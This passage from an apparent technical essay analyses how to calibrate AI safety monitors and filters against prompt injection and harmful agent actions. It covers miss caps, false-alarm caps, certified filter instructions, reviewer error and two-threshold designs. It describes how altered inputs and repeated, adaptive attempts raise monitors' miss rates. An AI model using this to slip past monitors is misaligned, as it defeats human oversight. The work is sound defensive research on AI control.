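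The 10% cap is more informative, though the sample is still very small. Both halves now allow a threshold, at the lowest harmful score. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, missed 1.0% of the injected instructions and blocked 78% of the users' own tasks (confidence interval 66% to 90%). A threshold at the lowest of 17 or 18 distinct scores would miss about 5.5% on average. Gemma probably missed fewer because it gave several injected instructions the same low score, so a threshold at that score blocked all of them and most of the harmless tasks.

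More data would help Gemma only to a limited extent. Its AUC on these items was 0.813. For normal curves with that AUC, the false-alarm rate at exactly 10% misses is about 51%.

Ray tested four caps on each monitor, for a total of 92 combinations. In 24 of them, the monitor blocked everything. In 42, the measured miss rate met the cap, but its upper confidence limit did not. Only the remaining 26 had an upper limit within the cap.

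AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly harmful agent tasks, gives a better idea of the monitors' own abilities because it is larger, with 176 harmful and 176 harmless items. Under a 10% miss cap, eight models blocked between 32% and 84% of the harmless tasks. Cohere's Command A missed 3% of the harmful tasks and blocked 38% of the harmless ones. When Ray loosened the cap to 20%, the model missed 16% and blocked 16%. The jump suggests that coarse scores again left few thresholds to choose from, so meeting the 10% cap meant using a threshold with a miss rate far below 10%.

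Heavy blocking doesn't stop an agent completely. In a separate experiment, Ray ran a live agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with a fixed-threshold filter that blocked 78% of the agent's proposed calls. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4. The agent was weak even without the filter, completing 25% of tasks, and with the filter it completed 18%. In the simulated office workspace, where no attack ever succeeded, the filter still reduced the share of tasks completed from 26% to 16%.

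### Certifying a filter's written instructions

For filters without a visible score, Jawad and colleagues calibrate the written instructions instead of a threshold. Their simpler method, CPS, works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled examples at random into 20% for writing instructions, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test.
2. Draw 20 samples from the first part and run an automatic prompt optimizer on each, which produces 20 candidate sets of instructions.
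3. Run every candidate on the harmful certification examples and count the attacks it misses.
4. Turn each count into an upper bound on the candidate's true miss rate.
5. Discard every candidate whose bound exceeds the cap.
6. Of those left, choose the one that lets through the most harmless certification examples.

The fourth step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. If a candidate misses k of m attacks, the bound is the highest true miss rate at which k or fewer misses would still have a given small probability. Deepset, one of the datasets, has 149 harmful certification examples. A candidate that misses five of them has a bound just under 10%, and one that misses six has a bound just over 10%, so a candidate can miss at most five, or 3.4%, and be certified at 10%. BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in text that a model reads, has 903 harmful examples, and a candidate can miss about 7.4%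 of them and still be certified at 10%.

Those figures include a correction for testing 20 candidates. Jawad and colleagues accept a 10% chance that the certificate is wrong. If each of 20 independent candidates had a 10% chance of an overly favourable bound, the chance of at least one such bound would be 88%. The last step makes this worse because it picks the most permissive survivor, so a permissive candidate that passed by luck is likely to be chosen. The Bonferroni correction divides the 10% by 20, which allows each candidate's bound only a 0.5% chance of failing. Kang and colleagues likewise divide the allowed failure probability when they certify several settings of their system at once.

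A score threshold doesn't need this correction. Raising the threshold can only add misses, so the operator can find the highest threshold that stays within the cap from one sorted list of scores. Instructions can't be ordered this way, and a small change in wording may raise or lower both misses and false alarms.

The correction requires fewer extra examples than one might expect. With no misses allowed, certifying a 10% cap takes 22 harmful examples for one candidate and 51 for 20 candidates. Certifying a 1% cap takes 230 and 528, respectively.

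The second method, CRISP, keeps generating new candidates, whereas CPS can choose only from those it starts with. In each round, CRISP takes the certified instructions that let through the largest number of harmless training examples and asks a language model to rewrite them to allow some of the harmless cases they still block. It also takes the uncertified instructions with the fewest misses and asks for versions that block some of the attacks they miss.

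Checking every rewrite against the same certification examples would gradually fit the instructions to those examples, making the bounds look better than they should. CRISP therefore limits how much information the search gets from them. It first computes a bound on the training examples and, if the rewrite fails, rejects it without using the certification examples. If the rewrite passes and the certification examples give an even lower bound, the search receives only confirmation that the check succeeded. Otherwise it receives a rounded estimate, which uses up part of a fixed allowance. The search stops when the allowance runs out.

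The next table gives error rates on the final test examples, with misses first and false alarms second. The filters were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Filter | Miss cap | BIPIA, CPS | BIPIA, CRISP | Deepset, CPS | Deepset, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 6% / 16% | 2% / 42% | None certified | 2% / 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 12% / 14% | 11% / 14% | 5% / 3% | 13% / 5% |
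| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25% / 12% | 20% / 14% | 16% / 4% | 11% / 4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | None certified | 1% / 22% | None certified | 4% / 6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | None certified | 14% / 15% | 9% / 1% | 5% / 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 17% / 14% | 18% / 11% | 15% / 0% | 9% / 0% |

Every certified set of instructions stayed within its cap on the test examples. With GPT-4o mini on BIPIA, CRISP passes 58% of harmless text at a 10% cap and 86% at caps of both 20% and 30%.

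CRISP's low pass rate at the 10% cap is due more to its search than to the cap. The search settled on instructions that missed only 2% of attacks, while CPS found instructions that met the same cap with a pass rate of 84%. Loosening the cap to 30% raised CPS's pass rate by only four points.

CPS certified nothing in four of the 12 settings. On BIPIA, a candidate could miss about 16.5% of the 903 attacks and still be certified at a 20% cap, so sample size can't be the main reason for the failure there. All 20 candidates for GPT-5.4 mini missed more than that. The optimizer that wrote them is designed to maximize average accuracy, and the instructions it produced for the same filter in a separate run missed 40% of BIPIA's attacks. On Deepset, the small sample makes certification at a 10% cap harder, but CRISP achieved it with the same examples. In one CRISP run on BIPIA, the starting instructions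 failed certification at 20% but passed after one rewrite. The rewritten instructions let through 50% of harmless text, and that share rose to 83% after ten rounds.

Jawad and colleagues also repeated the CRISP experiment with GPT-4o mini on 50 new random divisions of BIPIA. CRISP certified instructions in 49 divisions at a 20% cap and in all 50 at a 30% cap. None of the certified instructions exceeded their cap on the test examples, although the guarantee allows for failure in up to 10% of cases. Miss rates averaged 9% and 15%, about half of what each cap allowed. Because all 50 divisions came from the same pool of examples, the experiment checks the statistics but not how the instructions would handle other attacks.

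Certification doesn't make a filter unusually accurate either. PIGuard, a classifier with no certificate, missed 15% of BIPIA's attacks and blocked 14% of harmless text, similar to CRISP's rates under the 20% cap. The certificate adds a limit on the miss rate for attacks of the same kind.

All these caps are loose for a filter that guards bank transfers. Under a 1% cap, a candidate could miss at most one of BIPIA's 903 attacks and still be certified. Deepset's 149 attacks would also be too few to certify any of 20 candidates under that cap, even one that missed none.

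### From single actions to whole tasks

An agent that proposes many actions gives a filter many chances to miss. Ray considers a task of H steps that counts as unsafe if even one harmful action gets through. To keep the chance of an unsafe task below δ, the operator can cap the miss rate for each action at δ/H. (In the umbrella algorithm, δ was the chance that a guarantee fails. Here it is the cap for a whole task.)

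This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The steps needn't be independent, but the harmful actions the agent proposes must be exchangeable with the calibration examples.

Suppose the company wants at most a 10% chance that a task of ten actions is unsafe. It must then cap misses at 1% per action, which requires 99 harmful examples, compared with 9 for a 10% cap. With d = 3, tightening the cap from 10% to 1% raises the false-alarm rate per action from 4% to 25%.

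Dividing by H covers the case where every action in the task is harmful. In a simulation of 20-step tasks, Ray set δ at 5%, and 4.9% of the tasks were unsafe, so in that case the division was barely stricter than necessary. If a task never contained more than two harmful proposals, dividing by two would be enough. But the company would have to be sure of that number, and an agent that retries after a block can increase it.

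The other option is to calibrate on whole tasks. For each task, the operator records the lowest score among its harmful actions, because the task is unsafe if that action gets through. The operator then applies the conformal rule to these scores with a cap of δ. This method does not divide δ by H, and nine tasks are enough for a 10% cap. But it requires whole calibration tasks to be exchangeable with future ones, including how many harmful actions they contain and in what combinations.

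In Ray's version, tasks with no harmful action count as safe in the average, which makes the cap easy to meet when harm is rare. If 10 of the company's 10,000 daily tasks contain harm, no more than 0.1% of tasks can be unsafe even without a filter, which already meets a 10% cap. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate a phone's screen, also averages over all its calibration steps and caps the expected rate of harmful executions. To cap the miss rate itself, an operator has to calibrate on harmful tasks alone.

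Schirmer and colleagues do calibrate on unsafe sequences alone, but they define a miss differently. Their monitor checks one output as it is generated, and an alarm at any step counts as a catch. Suppose a task has five harmful steps and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing each. The chance that it misses all five is 0.001%, while the chance that it misses at least one is 41%. The first figure applies if one alarm stops the task before any damage, and the second if each harmful step is an irreversible action that the filter has to block separately.

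### Harmful inputs that change after calibration

Ray also asks what happens to the guarantee if someone alters harmful inputs after the operator has set the threshold. Suppose the alterations are limited in size, affect only what the monitor reads, and can raise the miss rate per action by at most η at any threshold. The chance of an unsafe task is then at most

δ + H × η

With δ = 10%, ten actions and an η of 5 percentage points, the limit rises from 10% to 60%. The operator can restore the original limit by calibrating each action to a stricter cap of δ/H − η, but only if η is smaller than δ/H. For the company, δ/H is 1%, so an η of half a percentage point would make the cap 0.5%. With d = 3, that cap requires 199 harmful examples and gives a false-alarm rate of 34%.

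The margin in Ray's experiment looks far larger than this. Ray made one fixed change to the text of all 35 injected instructions and scored them again with 11 monitors at an unchanged threshold. For eight monitors, the miss rate rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and two of them, both Claude models, missed slightly fewer of the altered instructions than of the originals.

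η has to cover every threshold, so a rise of 20 points at one of them rules out the correction for any cap of 20% or less. An operator might find a smaller margin by considering only the thresholds it would use, and Ray doesn't treat the experiment as settling whether the correction can work. But the certificate requires an upper bound on the margin, and testing more alterations can only give a lower bound.

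These certificates cover only the chance of missing a harmful item drawn at random from the same source as the calibration examples, so they don't cover an attacker who learns from each block and looks for items that get through. Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attempts separately from their guarantee. With up to 100 attempts at each of 30 attacks, the instructions that CRISP had certified at 10% let through no more than two of the 30. Instructions from a standard optimizer let through about 24 within 40 attempts. Part of CRISP's resistance involved a tradeoff, since the same instructions also blocked 42% of harmless text.

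## What safety can each rule promise?

A false-alarm cap limits how much work a monitor creates for reviewers, and a miss cap limits the share of harm that a filter lets through. Only the miss cap is a promise about safety, but it is harder to keep and to check.

### The two promises and their conditions

With the methods that certify one particular threshold, the false-alarm promise is:

> If the harmless calibration items and future harmless items are independent draws from the same distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the monitor will flag at most a share α of future harmless items.

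The miss promise has the same form:

If the harmful calibration items and future harmful items are independent draws from the same distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the filter will miss at most a share β of future harmful items.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* points out that guarantees of this kind still hold when the base rate changes, as long as the distribution within each class stays the same.

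For the company with the coding agents, a 1% false-alarm cap means an average of about 1,000 false alarms a day, whatever attackers do. Correct flags add only a few more when harm is rare. Statisticians call this method outlier detection. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) derives the guarantee from clean data alone and recommends choosing a score suited to the expected outliers. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) bounds the false-alarm rate at every threshold at once, so an operator can adjust the threshold later without collecting a new sample.

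The catch rate has no such support, because it is estimated from harmful examples that people have already tried, and the next attack may look different.

A miss cap covers the error that does the damage, but Jawad and colleagues warn that their certificate can become invalid if the mix of attacks, the users or the language model behind the filter changes. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the filter is useful. They prove that their chosen instructions let through almost as much harmless traffic as the best certified candidate, within about 12 percentage points for 20 candidates, 1,000 harmless examples and 95% confidence. But that candidate may itself block most harmless traffic.

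The company can check the false-alarm promise every day. Nearly all of its flags are false alarms, and if these are independent, one day's count measures a 1% rate to within about 0.06 percentage points. Reviewers have to search the unflagged actions to check a miss rate. Under a 1% miss cap with the better monitor (d = 3), the company leaves about 75,000 actions unflagged each day and misses one harmful action every ten days. Reviewers who opened 1,000 random unflagged actions a day would find a miss about once every two years.

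| | False-alarm cap | Miss cap |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Share of harmless items flagged | Share of harmful items missed |
| Examples needed | Harmless | Harmful |
| What can void it | A change in harmless work or in the models | A change in attacks or in the models, or attackers who adapt |
| What it leaves open | The catch rate | The share of harmless work blocked |
| Daily evidence at the company | About 1,000 false alarms | 0.1 misses among 75,000 unflagged actions |

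### Harmless traffic drifts too

Each guarantee is only as reliable as the operator's sample of the items it covers. Harmless work is plentiful and nobody designs it to defeat the monitor, so a false-alarm cap usually rests on better evidence than a miss cap.

One objection is that harmless traffic also changes, which voids the false-alarm promise in the same way. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, show how much the false-alarm rate can rise. They trained probes on the internal activations of language models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then updated the model but kept the same probe and threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would give the company's reviewers about 15,000 flags a day instead of 1,000. The AUC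 never changed by more than 0.006.

Eight of those ten increases came from a first set of nine comparisons, most of them between a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. Switching from one to the other is a bigger change than a company would normally make while a monitor is in use. In the second set, which mostly compared successive versions of instruction-following models, the false-alarm rate doubled in two of nine comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two sets, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

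The catch rate fell sharply only once, from 74% to 37%, when Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2. The false-alarm rate also dropped, to about a twentieth of its former level, so the monitor stayed within its false-alarm cap while catching half as much harm.

The promise can fail, as the objection says, but the operator can see the failure and repair it. Shire and Kim scored stored harmless prompts with the updated model and set a new threshold. In all nine comparisons of the first set, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, with no new labels. *SpecGuard* (2026), on detecting hidden triggers planted in language models, reaches a similar conclusion about changes in the input. Moving between conversations, mathematics, code and summaries shifted the scores of clean prompts. The detector could still tell clean prompts from triggered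 ones, but it needed a threshold calibrated on the traffic it would see.

An operator who has kept labelled attacks can score those again after a model update too, so the update is no worse for a miss cap than for a false-alarm cap. A miss cap is harder to recheck when the traffic changes, because the company's reviewers can clear 299 new harmless actions in less than a third of a day but would need about eight years of random auditing to find 299 new harmful ones. Attackers also have a reason to switch to whatever the filter misses, while ordinary users have no reason to set off more alarms.

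Unnoticed attacks in the harmless sample are a smaller threat to the workload promise, because they tend to lower the catch rate rather than push false alarms above the cap. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) also found this.

The argument depends on which examples are available, so it sometimes favours the miss cap. Schirmer and colleagues studied wrong mathematics solutions that were plentiful and undisguised. A miss cap on such errors can rest on evidence as good as any false-alarm cap. Before a product launches, though, its developer may have no representative sample for either cap.

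### How reviewer error changes the outcome

Under a 1% false-alarm cap, the weaker monitor (d = 2) flags 37% of harmful actions. If reviewers open every flag in time to prevent the action, and recognize 80% of the harmful actions they see, they stop about 30% of harmful actions (0.37 × 0.80).

Write s for this share. If n attempts are independent, the chance that all of them pass is

(1 − s)^n

For five attempts, that is 0.704^5, or 17%. The next table varies the monitor and the reviewers.

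| Catch rate | Share of flagged harm that reviewers recognize | Attempts stopped | Chance that five attempts all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 100% | 37% | 10% |
| 37% | 80% | 30% | 17% |
| 37% | 50% | 19% | 36% |
| 75% | 100% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 80% | 60% | 1% |
| 75% | 50% | 38% | 10% |

When reviewers recognize half of what they see, the better monitor does about as well as the weaker monitor does with perfect reviewers. Few of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command, so a 50% recognition rate isn't an especially pessimistic assumption.

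The second column has to refer to harmful actions that the monitor has flagged. Reviewers might recognize a larger share of these than of harmful actions in general, because an action that scores high enough to be flagged may also look worse to a person.

Reviewer error also weakens a miss cap if people make the final decision. If a monitor misses 1% of harm and reviewers recognize 80% of the harm it flags, about 21% gets through. The certificate covers only the monitor's verdict. A guardrail filter that blocks automatically avoids this loss.

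### When the first catch matters and when the first miss does

The calculation for five attempts treats a single catch as a success. That is reasonable if one catch lets the operator prevent further attempts, for example by shutting down a faulty agent or closing an attacker's account, and if any earlier missed attempts did limited damage. A modest catch rate can then be enough, because the chance of missing every attempt shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

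If one miss can do irreversible damage, such as publishing a password or paying a thief, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one miss in n harmful outputs:

1 − (1 − M)^n

With a miss rate of 1% and 100 independent harmful outputs, the chance of at least one miss is 63%. The company has ten harmful actions a day, so it would reach 100 in ten days. To keep the chance below 10% over 100 outputs, the miss rate would have to be about 0.1%. Setting a miss cap that strict requires 999 harmful examples, even for a guarantee that holds only on average.

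The same system can look good or bad depending on which question is asked. The weaker monitor with 80% reviewers has an 83% chance of stopping at least one of five attempts, but also a 99.8% chance of letting at least one through. A company that wants to learn whether any of its agents is misbehaving may accept those odds, but the system would be no use for guarding bank transfers.

### Audits afterwards and blocks beforehand

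If reviewers open flags only after the actions have taken effect, they detect harm without stopping it. On average, 1/s attempts take effect by the first detection, including the detected one, which is 3.4 when s is 30%. If the same agent makes ten attempts a day and reviewers open each flag a day late, it makes another ten before anyone intervenes, or about 13 in total.

An audit lets the company stop the agent, restore deleted files and look through the agent's earlier work, but the company cannot take back an email the agent has already sent.

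A block prevents the action but may leave the agent free to try again. At a miss rate of 1%, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the first block ended the session, the agent could get an attempt through only if its first one succeeded, so the chance would be 1%.

Ending the session at the first block is hard to combine with a miss cap. With d = 3, a 1% miss cap produces false alarms on 25% of harmless actions. If false alarms were independent across actions, this policy would cut short 94% of harmless ten-action tasks. Under a 1% false-alarm cap it would cut short about 10%, although the monitor would then miss a quarter of first harmful attempts. A severe response to each flag is therefore more practical if the company caps false alarms.

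### Why attempts may not be independent

A monitor that misses one attack is likely to miss a similar one. Suppose the weaker monitor's 37% catch rate is an average over two equally common kinds of attack, one it catches 74% of the time and one it never catches. If an attacker makes five attempts of the same kind, and reviewers again recognize 80% of flagged harm, the chance that all five pass is 51% instead of 17%. Any variation in catch rate between kinds of attack raises the chance that every attempt passes, even if the average stays the same.

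A first miss is less likely when the attacks in a series are similar. Suppose each series consists of 100 identical attacks, and a filter catches every kind of attack except one, which makes up 1% of series. The chance of any miss in a series is then 1%, compared with 63% if each attack independently had a 1% chance of being missed. But when the filter does miss, all 100 attacks get through, so the average is one miss per series in both cases.

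The monitor and the reviewer may also fail on the same items, which engineers call common-cause failure. Multiplying their separate failure rates then gives the wrong rate for both failing. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), on combining rule-based and language-model checks of agents' actions, cites Knight and Leveson's work on multi-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately in the hope that their errors won't coincide, and Knight and Leveson measured how far the errors coincide anyway.

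Layered defences against jailbreaks have a similar problem. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared seven safeguards and found that they didn't fail independently. Much of the overlap in their failures arose because some requests were easier than others to get answered even with no safeguard in place. Accounting for this removed 71% of the association between the safeguards that weren't guard models. In every comparison with enough data to tell, an estimate built from testing safeguards one at a time predicted fewer successful attacks than the assembled defence allowed. The estimate for refusals of harmless requests was also too low, at 60% compared with a measured 83%.

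### Catching what the model would refuse anyway

A monitor's catch rate can be accurate for a test set and still overstate how much safety the monitor adds, because the model refuses many harmful requests even without a monitor.

Karne separated these from the requests that a model would answer. He sampled eight responses from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, to each of 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The seven monitors kept their thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate. The table covers the version of the test set in which the model answered the most requests, 340 of the 647.

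| Monitor | Catch rate, all requests | Refused requests | Answered requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Linear activation probe | 43% | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention-based activation probe | 45% | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

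The monitors caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. In two other versions of the test set, where the model answered far fewer requests, the ratios ranged from 1.2 to 5.3.

The linear probe has a stated catch rate of 43%, but it catches only 21% of the requests that matter. If reviewers recognize 80% of flagged harm, this drop raises the chance that five independent attempts all get through from 12% to 40%. The probe's AUC of 0.91 does not reflect this drop.

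A larger audit budget would help only partly. When Karne raised the false-alarm rate of the four text-only monitors from 0.1% to 10%, the average ratio fell from 3.5 to 1.7. Adding a second monitor may not make up the rest, because 15 of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than they would if their failures were independent. The main results also held for a second model, Qwen3-32B, but all the requests were single messages in English.

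In an audit, flagging a request the model would refuse may reveal someone who will try again and eventually get an answer. Karne's claim that catching such a request adds nothing is therefore too strong for audits, though it is true of a filter whose only job is to block that request.

A miss cap has the same weakness if the calibration set mixes harmful requests the model answers with ones it refuses. If the model answers half of them, a filter that misses 10% overall could be missing 20% of those it answers. An operator can avoid this by calibrating only on the requests the model answers, but must identify them again whenever the model changes.

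### What happens when a filter starts blocking

Catch rates measured on recorded examples also leave out how an agent responds to a block. Ray's 949 AgentDojo episodes, run with and without a filter, include that response. Successful attacks fell from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4% with the filter, which blocked 78% of all proposed calls. The results varied across the simulated workplaces.

| Workplace | Episodes | Successful attacks, without and with filter | Calls blocked | Tasks completed, without and with filter |
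|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 12 and 0 | 91% | 38% and 38% |
| Slack | 105 | 25 and 3 | 60% | 22% and 16% |
| Travel | 140 | 8 and 1 | 62% | 11% and 6% |
| Office workspace | 560 | 0 and 0 | 85% | 26% and 16% |

The overall figures depend heavily on the office workspace, which accounted for more than half of the episodes but had no successful attacks. In the remaining episodes, the attack rate fell from 11.6% to 1.0%.

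Ray then repeated the 389 episodes from the other three workplaces. This time the filter reduced successful attacks from 38 to 9, compared with 45 to 4 in the first run. Both reductions are large, but the difference between them shows how much chance affects the exact figures. A more lenient filter, which blocked 12% of calls, achieved much less. In the repeated episodes, it prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without a filter, but 22 others succeeded only with the filter.

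Chance may explain some of those 22, but an agent can also respond to a block by trying a different attack. How often this happens can't be measured from logs recorded without a filter. Ray proves this limit with two hypothetical systems that behave identically and receive identical scores until their first action is blocked. After the block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new harmful action.

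When blocking an action changes what the agent does next, a single threshold may not be the best rule either. In a small worked model where a blocked agent gets one more try, Ray limits unsafe episodes to 5%. Under that limit, the best rule with one fixed threshold blocks an average of 1.14 harmless proposals per episode. The average falls to 0.55 with a rule that also uses the score of the action just blocked.

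These reruns used fixed thresholds, so they don't test a certificate for either cap. But a filter changes what its agents propose next, so its calibration examples should come from agents running with the filter on. Audits after the fact change the traffic less, because an agent that doesn't know it was flagged carries on as before until somebody intervenes.

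## Can one deployment cap both errors?

Neither of the company's two example monitors can keep both error rates at or below 1% with a single threshold. A monitor like these can still meet both caps if the operator sets two thresholds and sends every case that scores between them to a further check.

### Two thresholds and a middle zone

The miss cap sets the lower threshold and the false-alarm cap sets the upper one. With both caps at 1%, the system allows everything below the lower threshold, because only 1% of harmful actions score that low. It blocks or audits everything above the upper threshold, because only 1% of harmless actions score that high. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) gives fraud detection as an example: a system approves clearly legitimate payments, blocks highly suspicious ones and refers the rest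 to staff. The paper looks for the rule that refers the fewest cases while meeting both caps.

At the company with the coding agents, 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, would divide as follows.

| Separation | Score | Harmless actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2 | Below −0.33 | 37,200 | 0.1 |
| d = 2 | Between | 61,800 | 6.2 |
| d = 2 | Above 2.33 | 1,000 | 3.7 |
| d = 3 | Below 0.67 | 75,000 | 0.1 |
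| d = 3 | Between | 24,000 | 2.4 |
| d = 3 | Above 2.33 | 1,000 | 7.5 |

Both caps hold, but about 62% of harmless work falls in the middle with the weaker monitor and 24% with the better one. Because the curves are symmetric, the same shares of harmful work fall there too. If h is that share, and the further check has a false-alarm rate of F₂ and a miss rate of M₂ on the actions it receives, the whole system has

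false-alarm rate = 1% + h × F₂ and miss rate = 1% + h × M₂

If the further check gets 10% of each kind of case wrong, both error totals are 3.4% with d = 3 and 7.2% with d = 2. In both settings, the check adds more to each total than the caps do. To keep both totals at 2%, the check could get only about 4% of the middle cases wrong with the better monitor (d = 3) and 1.6% with the weaker one (d = 2). These middle cases are the hardest to tell apart.

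Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this design with their probes for detecting cyberattack requests. The probe handled requests it scored very low or very high, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the rest. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, although the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much. The share of requests sent to Flash is 8% in the paper's main text but about 3% in an appendix. Beyond a certain share, sending more requests to Flash made the result worse.

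Flash is far from perfect as a check, missing 8.6% of short attacks and flagging 14% of harmless questions about security on the full test sets. If Flash had the same error rates in the company's middle zone, the better monitor's totals would be 3.1% misses and 4.4% false alarms.

A further check also has to make different mistakes from the monitor's. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) sets the same condition for combining a probe with a model that uses more compute. The paper tested sending that model the items with scores nearest the median, but it advises against doing so in deployment. When harm is rare, the median item is clearly harmless. The company's median action scores about 0, well below the better monitor's lower threshold.

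The gain can also be small. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) simulated a check on AI agents. The check reads a short window, accepts or rejects the clear cases, and reads a longer window when unsure. It clearly beat a single check in only two of six settings, with 12% to 23% extra cost on harmless work, even though the researchers had tuned its thresholds on the test data.

### Which cases do the caps count?

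So far, the caps have covered all harmful and all harmless items, including those in the middle, which receive no decision. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* counts only the items that receive one. With d = 3, the monitor decides 7.6 of the ten harmful actions and wrongly allows 0.1, so its miss rate among decided cases is 1.3%, which exceeds a 1% cap. Meeting both caps on decided cases would widen the middle from 24% to 28% of harmless work with the better monitor, and from 62% to 81% with the weaker one.

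The paper's calibration method keeps both of these rates within their caps at once, with a probability the user chooses, however good or bad the score is. Caps on all items are simpler to calibrate, because harmless examples set the upper threshold and harmful examples set the lower one. But a system that leaves every item undecided makes no errors under that definition, so the two error rates mean little without the share of items left undecided.

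### When the caps conflict

Suppose the company blocks every action above the upper threshold and has reviewers judge the actions in the middle, with each reviewer judging 50 a day. With the better monitor, it needs 480 reviewers but has 20. The table shows the effects of different changes.

| Change | Actions in the middle each day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 24,000 | 480 |
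| Improve the monitor to d = 4 | 3,700 | 74 |
| Loosen the miss cap to 10% | 3,300 | 66 |
| Loosen the false-alarm cap to 5% | 20,000 | 400 |
| Cut traffic to 4,100 actions a day | 1,000 | 20 |

Loosening the false-alarm cap hardly helps, because most of the actions between the two thresholds score close to the lower one, which depends on the miss cap. Loosening it would also increase the number of harmless actions blocked each day from 1,000 to 5,000.

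Hiring 460 people would clear the queue but might not keep misses near 1%. If reviewers recognize 80% of the harm in the middle, the total miss rate is 5.8%.

The company could cut traffic by applying the two thresholds only to irreversible actions, such as payments and outgoing emails. If these make up 4,100 of the 100,000 actions, the current staff can judge the ones in the middle zone, but nobody would be left to audit the other 95,900. If the middle zone is still too large for the staff, the company can stop using agents for the actions that need the cap. For example, agents could prepare payments and a person could send them.

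If the company makes none of these changes, its 20 reviewers check 1,000 of the 24,000 actions and the system applies its default to the rest. A default of allowing them raises the miss rate to about 24%, and a default of blocking them raises the false-alarm rate to about 24%.

### Hard caps or a sum of costs

An operator can also put a price on each outcome and minimize the total. The theory goes back to Chow, who described the best trade-off between errors and undecided cases in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow called leaving a case undecided "rejecting" it, which in this setting means referring it to a further check. Suppose a miss costs m, a false alarm a and a referral r, and an action has probability q of being harmful. On average, allowing it costs q × m, blocking it costs (1 − q) × a, and referring it costs r. Referral is cheapest when

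r/m < q < 1 − r/a

If a referral carries a loss of 1, a false block 20 and a miss 10,000, the system should refer every action with between a 0.01% and a 95% chance of being harmful. At the company, an action that scores exactly 2.33 with the better monitor has only about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, so it should be referred, but a 1% false-alarm cap permits blocking it automatically.

Chow's rule needs correct probabilities, which are hard to get when harm is rare. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer the best when the probabilities contain errors, and reports that separate thresholds for each class did better on remote-sensing images.

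A hard cap on either error implicitly weights misses against false alarms. With d = 3 and one harmful action in 10,000, a threshold at the 1% false-alarm cap minimizes the total harm from errors only if a miss is about 840 times as harmful as a false alarm. At the 1% miss cap, the ratio is about 120,000. A company that switches from one cap to the other therefore changes the weight it gives a miss more than a hundredfold, perhaps without discussing it.

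A weighted sum of false alarms and misses doesn't show how many alarms reviewers must examine. Suppose the company fixes the ratio at 840 and harm becomes ten times as common. The threshold that minimizes the sum falls from 2.33 to 1.56, and false alarms rise from 1,000 to about 5,900 a day, six times what the reviewers can examine. The sum can also be low when the miss rate is high, as happened when Google DeepMind first gave misses a small weight.

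Weights can distinguish kinds of error that a single cap treats the same. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms a weight of 2 on harmless security questions and 50 on ordinary prompts. Gao describes both weights and a cap, but uses the cap because the experiments didn't measure what a review or a block costs. An operator who knows these costs can use them to choose among the thresholds that fit the audit budget.

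### Random audits of unflagged items

An operator who caps false alarms has to track misses separately. Reviewing flagged items shows how many flags are real, but not how much harm the monitor left unflagged. To estimate that, someone has to examine a random sample of unflagged items.

Lawyers face the same problem when software selects documents to hand over in a lawsuit. They check for missed documents with an elusion test, which samples what the software left out. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* (2018) describes a court order that required defendants to run this test on the documents their keyword search had left out. The defendants had to read about 2,400 documents to reach the required margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence.

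If random audits of unflagged items find no harm, we can be 95% confident that the share of unflagged items that are harmful is at most about three divided by the number of audits, by the same calculation as for the smallest calibration samples. Finding no harm in 300 audits limits the harmful share to about 1%, and finding none in 3,000 limits it to about 0.1%. Both figures hold only if reviewers recognize every harmful item they audit.

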